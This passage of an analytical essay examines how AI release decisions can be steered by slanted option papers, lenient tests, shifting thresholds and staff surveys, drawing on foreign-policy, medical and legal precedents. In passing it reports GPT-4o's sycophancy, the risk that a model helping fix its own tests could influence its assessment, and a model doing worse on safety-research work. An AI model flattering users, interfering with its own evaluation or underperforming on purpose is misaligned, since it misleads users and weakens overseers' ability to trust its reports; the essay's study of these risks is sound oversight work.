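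At an AI company, the difference in resources may be the hardest part to fix. The product team has analysts, revenue forecasts and regular contact with the chief executive. A safety reviewer who favours a month's delay may have only a weekend and a spreadsheet to prepare her case. Under George's scheme, leadership would lend her some analysts so that her option was as well prepared as the launch plan.

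*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* describes the result as a "mixed system", in which officials argue freely and the centre firmly manages the debate. George called the person who manages it the custodian and warned against giving the job to anyone who was also pushing a policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who sees both the draft Risk Report and the criticism of it, does part of a custodian's work. But the officer is also one of the two people who decide, so it is hard for them to manage the debate neutrally.

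Critics doubted that a custodian would have enough influence. Robert Cutler, who managed national security business for President Eisenhower, seems to have had too little for the role. Debate also takes time, and a leader who has already decided can hold one for show. George (1972), in *Rejoinder to “Comment” by I. M. Destler*, cited cases where multiple advocacy had apparently helped, including the Indochina crisis of 1954, when Eisenhower decided against sending American forces, and the Cuban missile crisis. George, the idea's main supporter, picked these cases without counting the well-argued decisions that went badly. They make it plausible that organised debate can help, but give little idea of how often it does.

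A remedy that takes fewer resources is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured course. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review that George co-wrote, concluded from three decades of research that appointing one helps somewhat against conformity but is very hard to do well.

Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest one reason. In two studies from 2001, people discussed a problem in small groups while one member argued against the majority. In some groups the dissenter seemed sincere, and in others everyone knew the experimenters had assigned her the role. *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* reported that real dissent made people think more about the opposing view, whereas the assigned advocate led them to think of more support for their own first opinion. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic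 Dissent* compared a real dissenter with three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three.

Small groups in a laboratory have much less at stake than executives with a launch date, so the size of the difference may not carry over to them. Still, if one of a company's testers doubts that a model is safe, the company should send that tester to the meeting rather than a colleague assigned to argue her view. An assigned critic makes more sense when everyone actually agrees.

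### A paper on a borderline model

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 15 October. It uses five tests to check whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability in biology, and the model scored below the threshold on three and above it on two. A drafter who wants the launch to go ahead could write the paper in the middle column below, which a colleague then rewrites.

| | Slanted paper | Rewritten paper |
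|---|---|---|
| Question | How should we launch on 15 October? | Should we release this model and, if so, when and to whom? |
| Options | Launch without the new filters; launch with them; cancel the model | Launch to everyone with the new filters; launch to a few vetted customers; wait four weeks for a laboratory study; do not release this version |
| Evidence | "Most tests were below the threshold" | Three tests below and two above, with the testers' competing explanations |
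| Cost of waiting | $50 million | $50 million, including the loss to users, with the assumptions |
| Cost of releasing | "Low and manageable" | A range for the expected harm, with the assumptions and the estimator's name |
| Recommendation | Launch with the new filters, as agreed with the chief executive's office | The product team's and the reviewers' recommendations, side by side |

Nothing in the slanted paper is false, but it includes launching without the new filters only to make the favoured option, launching with them, look better. Launching without them would happen on the same date and bring in about the same money, with less protection. Cancelling the model is the other extreme, and few executives would do that because of two doubtful test results. Launching with the filters looks moderate beside both. The colleague removes the option of launching without filters and adds the options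 that a worried but reasonable person would suggest.

She also counts the costs of release as carefully as the costs of waiting. Let *p* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *s* the chance that the laboratory study would detect it if so, *L* the expected harm from releasing such a model with the present safeguards, and *D* the cost of the four-week wait. If the company would prevent the harm after a bad result, waiting is worth its cost when

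*p* × *s* × *L* > *D*

With a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold and an 80% chance that the study would detect it, a wait that costs $50 million is worth it if the expected harm (*L*) is more than about $310 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar attack is an expected harm of $1 billion, so on that estimate the company should wait. If the expected harm is only $100 million, it should launch. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out false alarms. Some executives will reasonably distrust any figure for *L*, but those who read only the slanted paper wouldn't learn that their decision depended on it.

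The rewritten paper may still lead to a launch on 15 October. The chief executive might judge the two high scores to be flukes, but to act on that judgement he would have to reject a four-week wait, with the reviewers' reasons in front of him.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company is also moving more than 100 additional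 employees to safety and security work, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Neither the passage announcing the delay nor the press reports on it mention an option paper. Outsiders can't tell whether staff wrote one, what it recommended or whether leadership followed it.

They can see a few of the alternatives. Anthropic could have begun in November as planned, and it may wait beyond January. Amodei also rejects stopping or pausing AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That puts the six-week delay between carrying on and stopping, where Kissinger's officials would have put it. It may well still be the best choice. But the passage on the delay doesn't compare it with, say, a three-month delay or a halt to the experiments that improve future models.

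Outsiders have proposed a pause that everyone joins as one alternative. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. The question is fair, because the worry about authoritarian states is a much weaker objection to a joint pause than to pausing alone. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

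Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose modelling suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two to three weeks of delay. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small presumably mainly because research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The group expects this to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps this up throughout the period of fastest progress. If a drafter gave only the length of each measure, leaders would think the six-week delay was three times as strong as the 14-day wait, when by these estimates it is several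 times weaker.

However, Amodei said the main purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment. If the extra weeks stop someone from stealing the weights, the estimate of two to three days misses most of the benefit. Leaders would need both figures to compare the delay with anything else, and only the one from outside the company is easy to find.

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. This is very likely the same delay, though by the end of November the reasons given included alignment as well as security. The company's thinking may have changed,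 or the filing may have focused on theft because it was written for investors. A dated option paper would show which reasons staff gave at the time.

It would also answer a more basic doubt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but it doesn't show how firm the November plan was.

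The delay is also a reminder that pressure from leaders can favour caution. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. If staff wrote an option paper after that, they knew which answer he would welcome, and a colleague who thought the delay pointless might have kept quiet. People who worry about AI risk will mind this pressure less than pressure to launch, but it leaves the analysis no more independent.

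OpenAI, which paused some of its own training in August and September, has also given only a partial account. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns its researchers raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This is encouraging evidence that staff can change a launch. It would be more useful to know what else the researchers proposed, and whether leadership's list of options included a halt before they objected.

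### Safeguards while the paper is still a draft

The easiest safeguard is to keep the commissioning note, the message requesting the paper. It should show who asked, when, what the question was and whether the person named a launch date or a preferred answer. In Anthropic's case, a note written before the delay could have confirmed the November start. Executives can avoid leaving a written record by asking in conversation, so the drafter should also write down spoken requests and send a copy to whoever made them.

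Reviewers should be able to add an option that the drafter can't remove. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can already propose different conditions for a release, but by the time it does, someone may have promised a customer a date. A reviewer who joins at the drafting stage can have the effects of a four-week wait estimated while the schedule is still easy to change. Papers would get longer, and a few reviewers would add options just to make a point, so a limit of one added option per review team seems sensible. Every release paper should include "Do not release this version" by default, so that no team has to use its one addition on it.

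Reviewers should also record and date their recommendation before leaders state a preference. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, that President Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that advisers would speak more freely. The head of an AI company can do the same, but it helps less if he has already published an essay on the subject or announced a launch. Reviewers should therefore write down their view as soon as the test results arrive, and before they talk to the chief executive's deputy. They must be free to change their minds, provided the first version stays on file with the reason for the change. A new experiment is a good reason to move from "wait" to "release", but if a reviewer did so after nothing more than a talk with the chief of staff, the board should ask what he told her.

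## How tests and thresholds can be fitted to a planned release

A reviewer who writes down her view as soon as the test results arrive still depends on whoever picked the tests. Every test produces some errors, and whoever picks the test can choose which kinds. Two economists worked out how much this choice can influence a reader when the results are honest and the reader knows exactly what is happening.

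### A prosecutor who hides nothing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a judge who convicts a defendant if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report everything he finds.

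Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation she convicts 30 defendants out of 100. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one. He picks an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people and clears the other 40. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she works out the probability of guilt with Bayes' rule:

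0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough for her, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't increase the number of verdicts she gets right. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70 times. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

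The same arithmetic applies to a release. Suppose that 80 out of 100 models are safe and that a board approves a model only if it is at least 95% sure the model is safe. A perfect test would get 80 models approved. A company that wanted more approvals would look for a test that passes all the safe models and four of the dangerous ones, since 80 out of 84 is just over 95%. In general, if a share *p* of models is safe and the board demands a higher certainty *t*, the company can get at most *p*/*t* of its models approved. The stricter the board, the fewer dangerous models the company can get approved this way. By this reasoning, the company has no reason to test if the board would approve an untested model.

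The prosecutor's investigation never clears a guilty person, so anyone it clears is certainly innocent, while an incriminating result means no better than an even chance of guilt. The equivalent at an AI company would be a set of tests that flags a model only when the danger is beyond doubt and passes the uncertain cases.

The example depends on some strong assumptions: the judge knows exactly how the investigation works, and the prosecutor can't suppress a result. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor may withhold findings, as long as he chooses in public how much to learn and any findings he reveals are verifiable. Unlike the judge, people who read a system card usually don't know how often a test misses a dangerous model. But the developer seldom knows that either, so it could hardly tune a test as finely as the prosecutor tunes his investigation. The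 example proves that honest results can be used to steer a decision, but it doesn't show whether any company does this.

### A fault that no test measured

A company can also get good test results because it has no test for the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

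OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of a new model version looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' unease to weigh against the favourable results. It released the model on the strength of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

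The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If so, the trial measured much the same thing the training had rewarded, and a more flattering model could score higher on it.

Nothing in the account suggests that anyone left out the missing test on purpose. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the quantitative results look good. The promise is sensible but hard to keep, because someone who wants to launch can cite those results.

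### How hard and how long to test

A model may fail a task that it could do with better tools, or refuse a question that a determined user could get it to answer. Testers therefore have to draw out its abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available scaffold (software that gives a model tools and guides it through many steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method.

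Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the choice of test set-up can affect whether a model reaches a threshold. In one task the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of an expert's work. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. This was more than double its result with the standard scaffold, so a tester who used only the standard one would have reported that the model fell short of 300-fold. Anthropic reported the higher figure and took it as a sign that its usual tools might be limiting the model's performance.

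OpenAI once promised to test versions of its models that it had specially trained to do well in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the April 2025 framework had dropped the promise, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The framework now gives such training as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights. One argument for the change is that customers without the weights have fewer ways to retrain the model, but it also removes one of the tests most likely to produce an unwelcome result.

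A short deadline works like a lenient test, because extra time can only add to the abilities testers find. Obsolete also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson replied that its practices were still rigorous and that such descriptions weren't very fair. Outside testers work to short deadlines too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological risks. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that he thought the few days outsiders got with the model weren't enough, although he expected that he would have been fine with its release after proper testing.

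Giving testers less time can make a newer model look safer. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists used a model to help them write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The group that used Opus 4.6 had three days and made 6.6 critical errors on average, out of a possible 18. An earlier group, which used its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had four days and made 5.6. The higher error count made the new model look less dangerous, but the shorter time may explain the difference. Anthropic itself noted the difference in time.

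Anthropic also lowered the warning threshold for this trial. It had previously treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it reduced the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a protocol into a laboratory. Opus 4.6's users averaged 6.6 errors, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect its release. If a later model's users averaged three errors, that would be a warning sign under the old threshold but not under the new one.

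Deadlines also push staff to rely on the model they are testing. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company warned that a model with bad goals could use such work to influence its own assessment. A model may also do such work badly. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse on work framed as safety research.

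### Asking the staff

Anthropic used to have a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic built tests on which a low enough score would rule this ability out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a score of 0.604 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. Three months later, most of the automated tests were too easy for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of its own employees, as it had partly done for Opus 4.5.

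| | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 16 technical staff from a wider range of jobs |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools? |
| Rule-out line set in advance | Under half say yes, and the median estimate of the productivity boost is below threefold | None |
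| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 said this was unlikely, 3 likely, and 2 already possible |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |

The November survey had a stated but generous cutoff. Even if eight of the 18 respondents had said the model would replace a junior researcher, Anthropic could still have ruled out that it had crossed the threshold, provided the productivity estimates were low enough. The February survey had no cutoff. Anthropic said the survey was meant to inform the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most areas of work.

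The February result went from five worrying answers to none because Anthropic contacted all five people. It had reason to follow up, since several had given inconsistent answers, for example that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection.

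Nobody seems to have followed up in the same way with the 11 who answered "unlikely". Some of them may also have misread the question, or might have changed their minds after a conversation. If a company rechecks only the answers it finds worrying, its corrections can only lower the number of worrying answers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds details that Anthropic shared with the reviewers. One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. METR therefore thought it inaccurate to claim that no participant believed the threshold had been met, and expected Anthropic to correct this. Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out. The table with the main question covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three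 months.

METR considered the wording of the answers a more serious problem than the follow-up. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior colleague, the survey would have shown 0 of 16, despite a substantial chance, by their estimates, that the model had reached a major threshold. METR also doubted that people can judge a model's abilities this way, since its own experiments had found that developers were poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

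Even so, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, and its decision not to counts in its favour.

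The survey was weak evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but Anthropic had little to gain from a favourable result. A model over the threshold would have needed a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a report of that kind anyway and published it within days of the launch.

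By September 2026 the method had changed again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes no staff survey among its tests of research ability, and the company no longer runs the old automated tests. It relies most on its employees' daily experience with the model. It also tracks a combined index of many benchmarks and uses an internal test called CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of technical problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Anthropic expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85% on CoBench. METR tested the model for ten business days and reached a similar conclusion. It also suspected that employees had earlier overestimated their own productivity gains, which suggests that staff surveys can also overstate a model's abilities.

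CoBench improves on the February survey because it has a number that a later model could visibly exceed. But the threshold has also changed. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. A model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior ones would have crossed the old threshold and might not cross the new one. Anthropic can reply that it now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, so less depends on any single threshold.

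### Showing a danger or ruling it out

Any threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases. A company can release a model unless reviewers show that it is dangerous, or require stronger safeguards unless they rule the danger out. These rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same test scores, so whoever chooses between them after seeing the scores has a great deal of power over the decision.

Companies have sometimes applied stronger protections without establishing that a model had crossed the threshold for them. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.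 OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution". Anthropic still treats its most capable models as over the equivalent threshold, while admitting that it is hard to be fully confident either way.

These decisions are some of the best public evidence that an assessment can go against a company's commercial interest. The extra filters cost money and sometimes block legitimate customers, and a company that wanted to avoid them could have used the inconclusive tests as an excuse.

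Caution is easier, however, when the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had been preparing the stronger protections before it released Opus 4. It reported substantial uncertainty about whether Opus 4.6 crossed the next biological threshold, which would have required another level of protection, but concluded that it didn't. That may have been correct, since the biologists in its trial still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified suitable safeguards, so a cautious reading could disrupt its work far more than adding a few filters would. Outsiders can therefore judge how firmly a company holds to the cautious rule by looking at cases where applying it would have delayed a launch.

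Anthropic also took a less cautious step before releasing Opus 4. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, it amended the security standard that the model was about to need. The standard is meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, but after the amendment it no longer covered theft by "sophisticated insiders", a group that included employees with access to systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected on the forum LessWrong that a company shouldn't weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access.

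Anthropic may have been right that the original standard promised too much, since it is very hard to stop a trusted employee from stealing something she needs for her work. But a company that discovers this a week before a launch can keep the standard, announce that the model doesn't fully meet it, and explain why it is going ahead. Readers then learn that the company has made an exception, which they could miss if it changed the standard and reported that the model complies.

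OpenAI has stated in advance that it might relax its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. One objection to the policy is that two companies could keep relaxing their requirements in response to each other, but anyone can check a later decision against what OpenAI wrote.

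### "Holistic judgment" and an aircraft that was safe anyway

OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but the final determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable because a test may turn out to have a bug, or a model may have seen the answers during training, and a broken score should not decide a release. Mowshowitz nevertheless complained that the formal tests for Opus 4.6 had stopped being informative and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", though he added that every other company's system was worse.

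Holistic judgment leaves room for the judges' existing beliefs, and an accident in another field shows how a shared belief can undermine a document that looks careful. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

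Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for some thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. BAE Systems presented its work as finished while more than 40% of the hazards were still open, and QinetiQ supported the result without checking it properly.

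Haddon-Cave could explain the favourable answer without finding that anyone had ordered it. The engineers believed the conclusion, so they accepted a weak argument for it. A chief executive doesn't need to pressure reviewers who think this way to get a favourable answer.

AI companies also rely on earlier evidence of safety, as BAE relied on the Nimrod's thirty years of flight. Anthropic judged that letting Opus 4.6 work on its own tests carried no significant risk, partly because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals. Its position is better than BAE's because it had also looked for such goals and found none. But if the belief were false, a model that had interfered with the tests would make the error hard to discover. METR also appeals to a track record when it argues from months of public use. This argument is fairly good, because thousands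 of people trying to get useful research out of a model would probably have noticed if it could do a scientist's job. A track record is weaker evidence against a rare fault, since the Nimrod fleet flew for decades with its fire hazard before the hazard killed anyone.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would set out to find what could go wrong. A new name won't do much alone, but it makes looking for risks part of finishing the job.

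### Committing to tests in advance

A stronger remedy, tried in medicine and psychology, is to require researchers to declare what they will measure before a study begins. This matters because a study with many possible outcomes has many chances of a lucky result. If a useless drug is tested on 12 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

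In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. All of the later trials had been publicly registered with the main outcome declared in advance, a practice that began around 2000 and that none of the earlier trials had followed.

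Registration probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 57% to 8%. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which left less for a new drug to add, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations, such as a change in how often trials used a placebo, but they couldn't isolate the effect of registration because they were comparing trials from two different periods.

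*An Excess of Positive Results* (Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports from the same period. For a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the study's plan and the journal agrees to publish it before anyone knows the results. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. Part of the gap comes from the kind of study, because more than half of the registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier work. But even among the registered reports of original studies, only half got a positive result. Researchers may also prefer the format for ideas they doubt, which would widen the gap without any bias in the ordinary papers.

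Both comparisons suggest that people find what they hope for much less often when they have to commit to a plan in advance. Nobody appears to have measured this for AI safety tests, and the hoped-for result there is different. A psychologist usually hopes to find an effect, which takes some work even if she cheats, whereas a developer with a launch date hopes to find no problems, which is easy if the testing is brief or the tools are poor. A plan for a safety test would therefore have to fix the minimum effort as well as the threshold: the number of days, the scaffold, the model version, and the number of attempts at each task.

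AI tests also become outdated faster than heart trials. A test plan written in January may be useless by June because every new model gets full marks, as happened with Anthropic's research tasks. Developers need to be able to revise their tests more often than medical researchers do, which gives them more opportunities to change the tests to suit a planned release.

A more basic limit of pre-registration is that a company can still choose a lenient test at the start. Public commitment only stops it from choosing how to read the results afterwards. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example would satisfy pre-registration, because he chooses his investigation before he knows the result, tells the judge exactly how it works and reports everything. Registered reports deal with this problem better than plain registration because someone other than the researcher has to accept the plan.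 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already approves the threat models, and it could approve the tests, the minimum effort and the rule for doubtful cases at the same time.

Staff would still need to respond to surprises. They could add tests after seeing the results, since an extra test can uncover a danger that the planned ones missed. But they would have to report every test, and they couldn't use a later pass to dismiss an earlier warning. If they found a bug in a test, they could correct it and publish both scores. A change that makes a threshold harder to reach, or a safeguard easier to satisfy, would apply only from the next model. Under that rule, Anthropic would have judged Opus 4.6 by the old threshold of 4.5 critical errors, with the same result. It would have had to release Opus 4 under the old security standard, admit it was making an exception, or wait.

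## How to tell whether the analysis came before the decision

Tests that reviewers fix in advance can't change a decision that leadership has already made. American lawyers call it predetermination when an agency commits to an outcome before finishing the analysis that should inform it. Judges have to determine whether this happened from contracts, letters and drafts, usually while the agency's lawyers deny it. The cases concern government bodies, and their rules don't bind AI companies. But the judges had to explain which facts persuaded them, and someone could look for the same kinds of facts in the history of a release.

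### A whaling contract and a late study

In 1995 the Makah, a tribe in Washington state, asked the US government to help them resume hunting gray whales after a break of seventy years. They needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed a contract with the tribe, promising to propose a quota once the Makah had prepared a statement of need, and to help manage the hunt. NOAA proposed the quota that June, then withdrew the proposal for lack of votes.

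By then NOAA had not published a study of the hunt's effects on the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider such effects before taking major action, but they may still go ahead afterwards. In June 1997 a lawyer for two campaign groups complained. In July NOAA promised a study, and it released a draft 28 days later. On 13 October it signed a second contract with the tribe, and four days later it issued the final study, which found no significant impact. The commission met the next day and approved a quota.

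Opponents of the Makah tribe's whale hunt sued, and the Ninth Circuit ruled for them two to one in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000). An agency has to do its study before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the majority thought NOAA's 1996 contract with the tribe was such a commitment. NOAA hadn't made its promise conditional on the study's result, so a finding of serious harm might have forced it to break its word. The judges also noticed that the study described whether to support the Makah as the "decision to be made", although NOAA had settled that in writing more than a year earlier.

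The majority accepted that an agency may prefer one course from the start, and may even name it during the study, as long as it doesn't bind itself before the study is finished.

The judges wondered whether officials who had already promised to support the whale hunt could be trusted to study it again, and considered ordering a much fuller study. Instead, they told NOAA to suspend the contract and start afresh, and required the government to show, if anyone sued again, that the new study was objective. The government approved the hunt again without the fuller study, and opponents sued again. In *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit required the fuller study. The second approval may mean that the first study had been right about the whales, or that the agency had never reconsidered.

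Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, dissenting in the first case, made several points that are hard to dismiss. Nobody had identified an error in the study, which ran to 200 pages with its appendices. He didn't think the contract was irreversible, because nobody could harpoon a whale under it until further regulations were in place. An expensive study would have been a waste if the commission had never approved a quota. He also predicted that if courts treat signs of a preference as evidence of bias, officials will move them off the written record "into the land of winks and nods", and will pick authors whose views they already know.

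Kleinfeld wanted judges to read the study and ask whether it was accurate and fair. Another appeals court came closer to this approach in a 2005 case about a Navy landing field within five miles of a refuge where nearly 100,000 waterfowl spend the winter. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *National Audubon Soc'y v. Department of the Navy*, the court found the Navy's study deficient because it did not evaluate the effects on what made the area biologically unusual. A reader can find that fault in the study's content without knowing what anyone at the Navy wanted.

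His approach works best when outsiders can check the content. Environmental studies are public, and opponents can hire their own biologists. Readers of a system card usually can't repeat the tests or see which ones the company left out, so they can judge less from the text and the dates matter more. But Kleinfeld's prediction about winks and nods applies to a company at least as well as to an agency.

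### The American rules in 2026

In the whaling decision, the Ninth Circuit relied on a regulation that barred agencies from using a study "to rationalize or justify decisions already made". The White House's Council on Environmental Quality has since withdrawn that regulation and all its others under NEPA. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final. Each agency now writes its own NEPA procedures.

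The idea remains in a weaker form. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, which is optional for agencies, still includes a provision against taking any action that would "limit the choice of reasonable alternatives" before they record a decision. The Interior Department's handbook keeps a similar limit, according to the Conservation Lands Foundation's *New NEPA Regulations and Guidance*.

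Courts have also become more deferential. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on these studies. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of later rulings, found that agencies won more than 80% of them. Even when agencies lose, judges now often send the study back without cancelling the decision.

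But agencies do still lose for this reason. WilmerHale describes a ruling in Alaska against the Forest Service, which had built growth projections into its statement of a project's purpose. The court held that this made the purpose so narrow that it effectively fixed the outcome and shut out reasonable alternatives. No contract had committed the agency to an outcome here. The problem was how it framed the question, as it is when someone asks staff how to launch a model on 15 October. In December 2025 a federal court in Montana cancelled approvals for a forest project near Yellowstone because the file lacked the specific analyses the law required. The National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026) concludes that agencies can't put off a required review until after they approve a project.

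### A good reason that wasn't the real one

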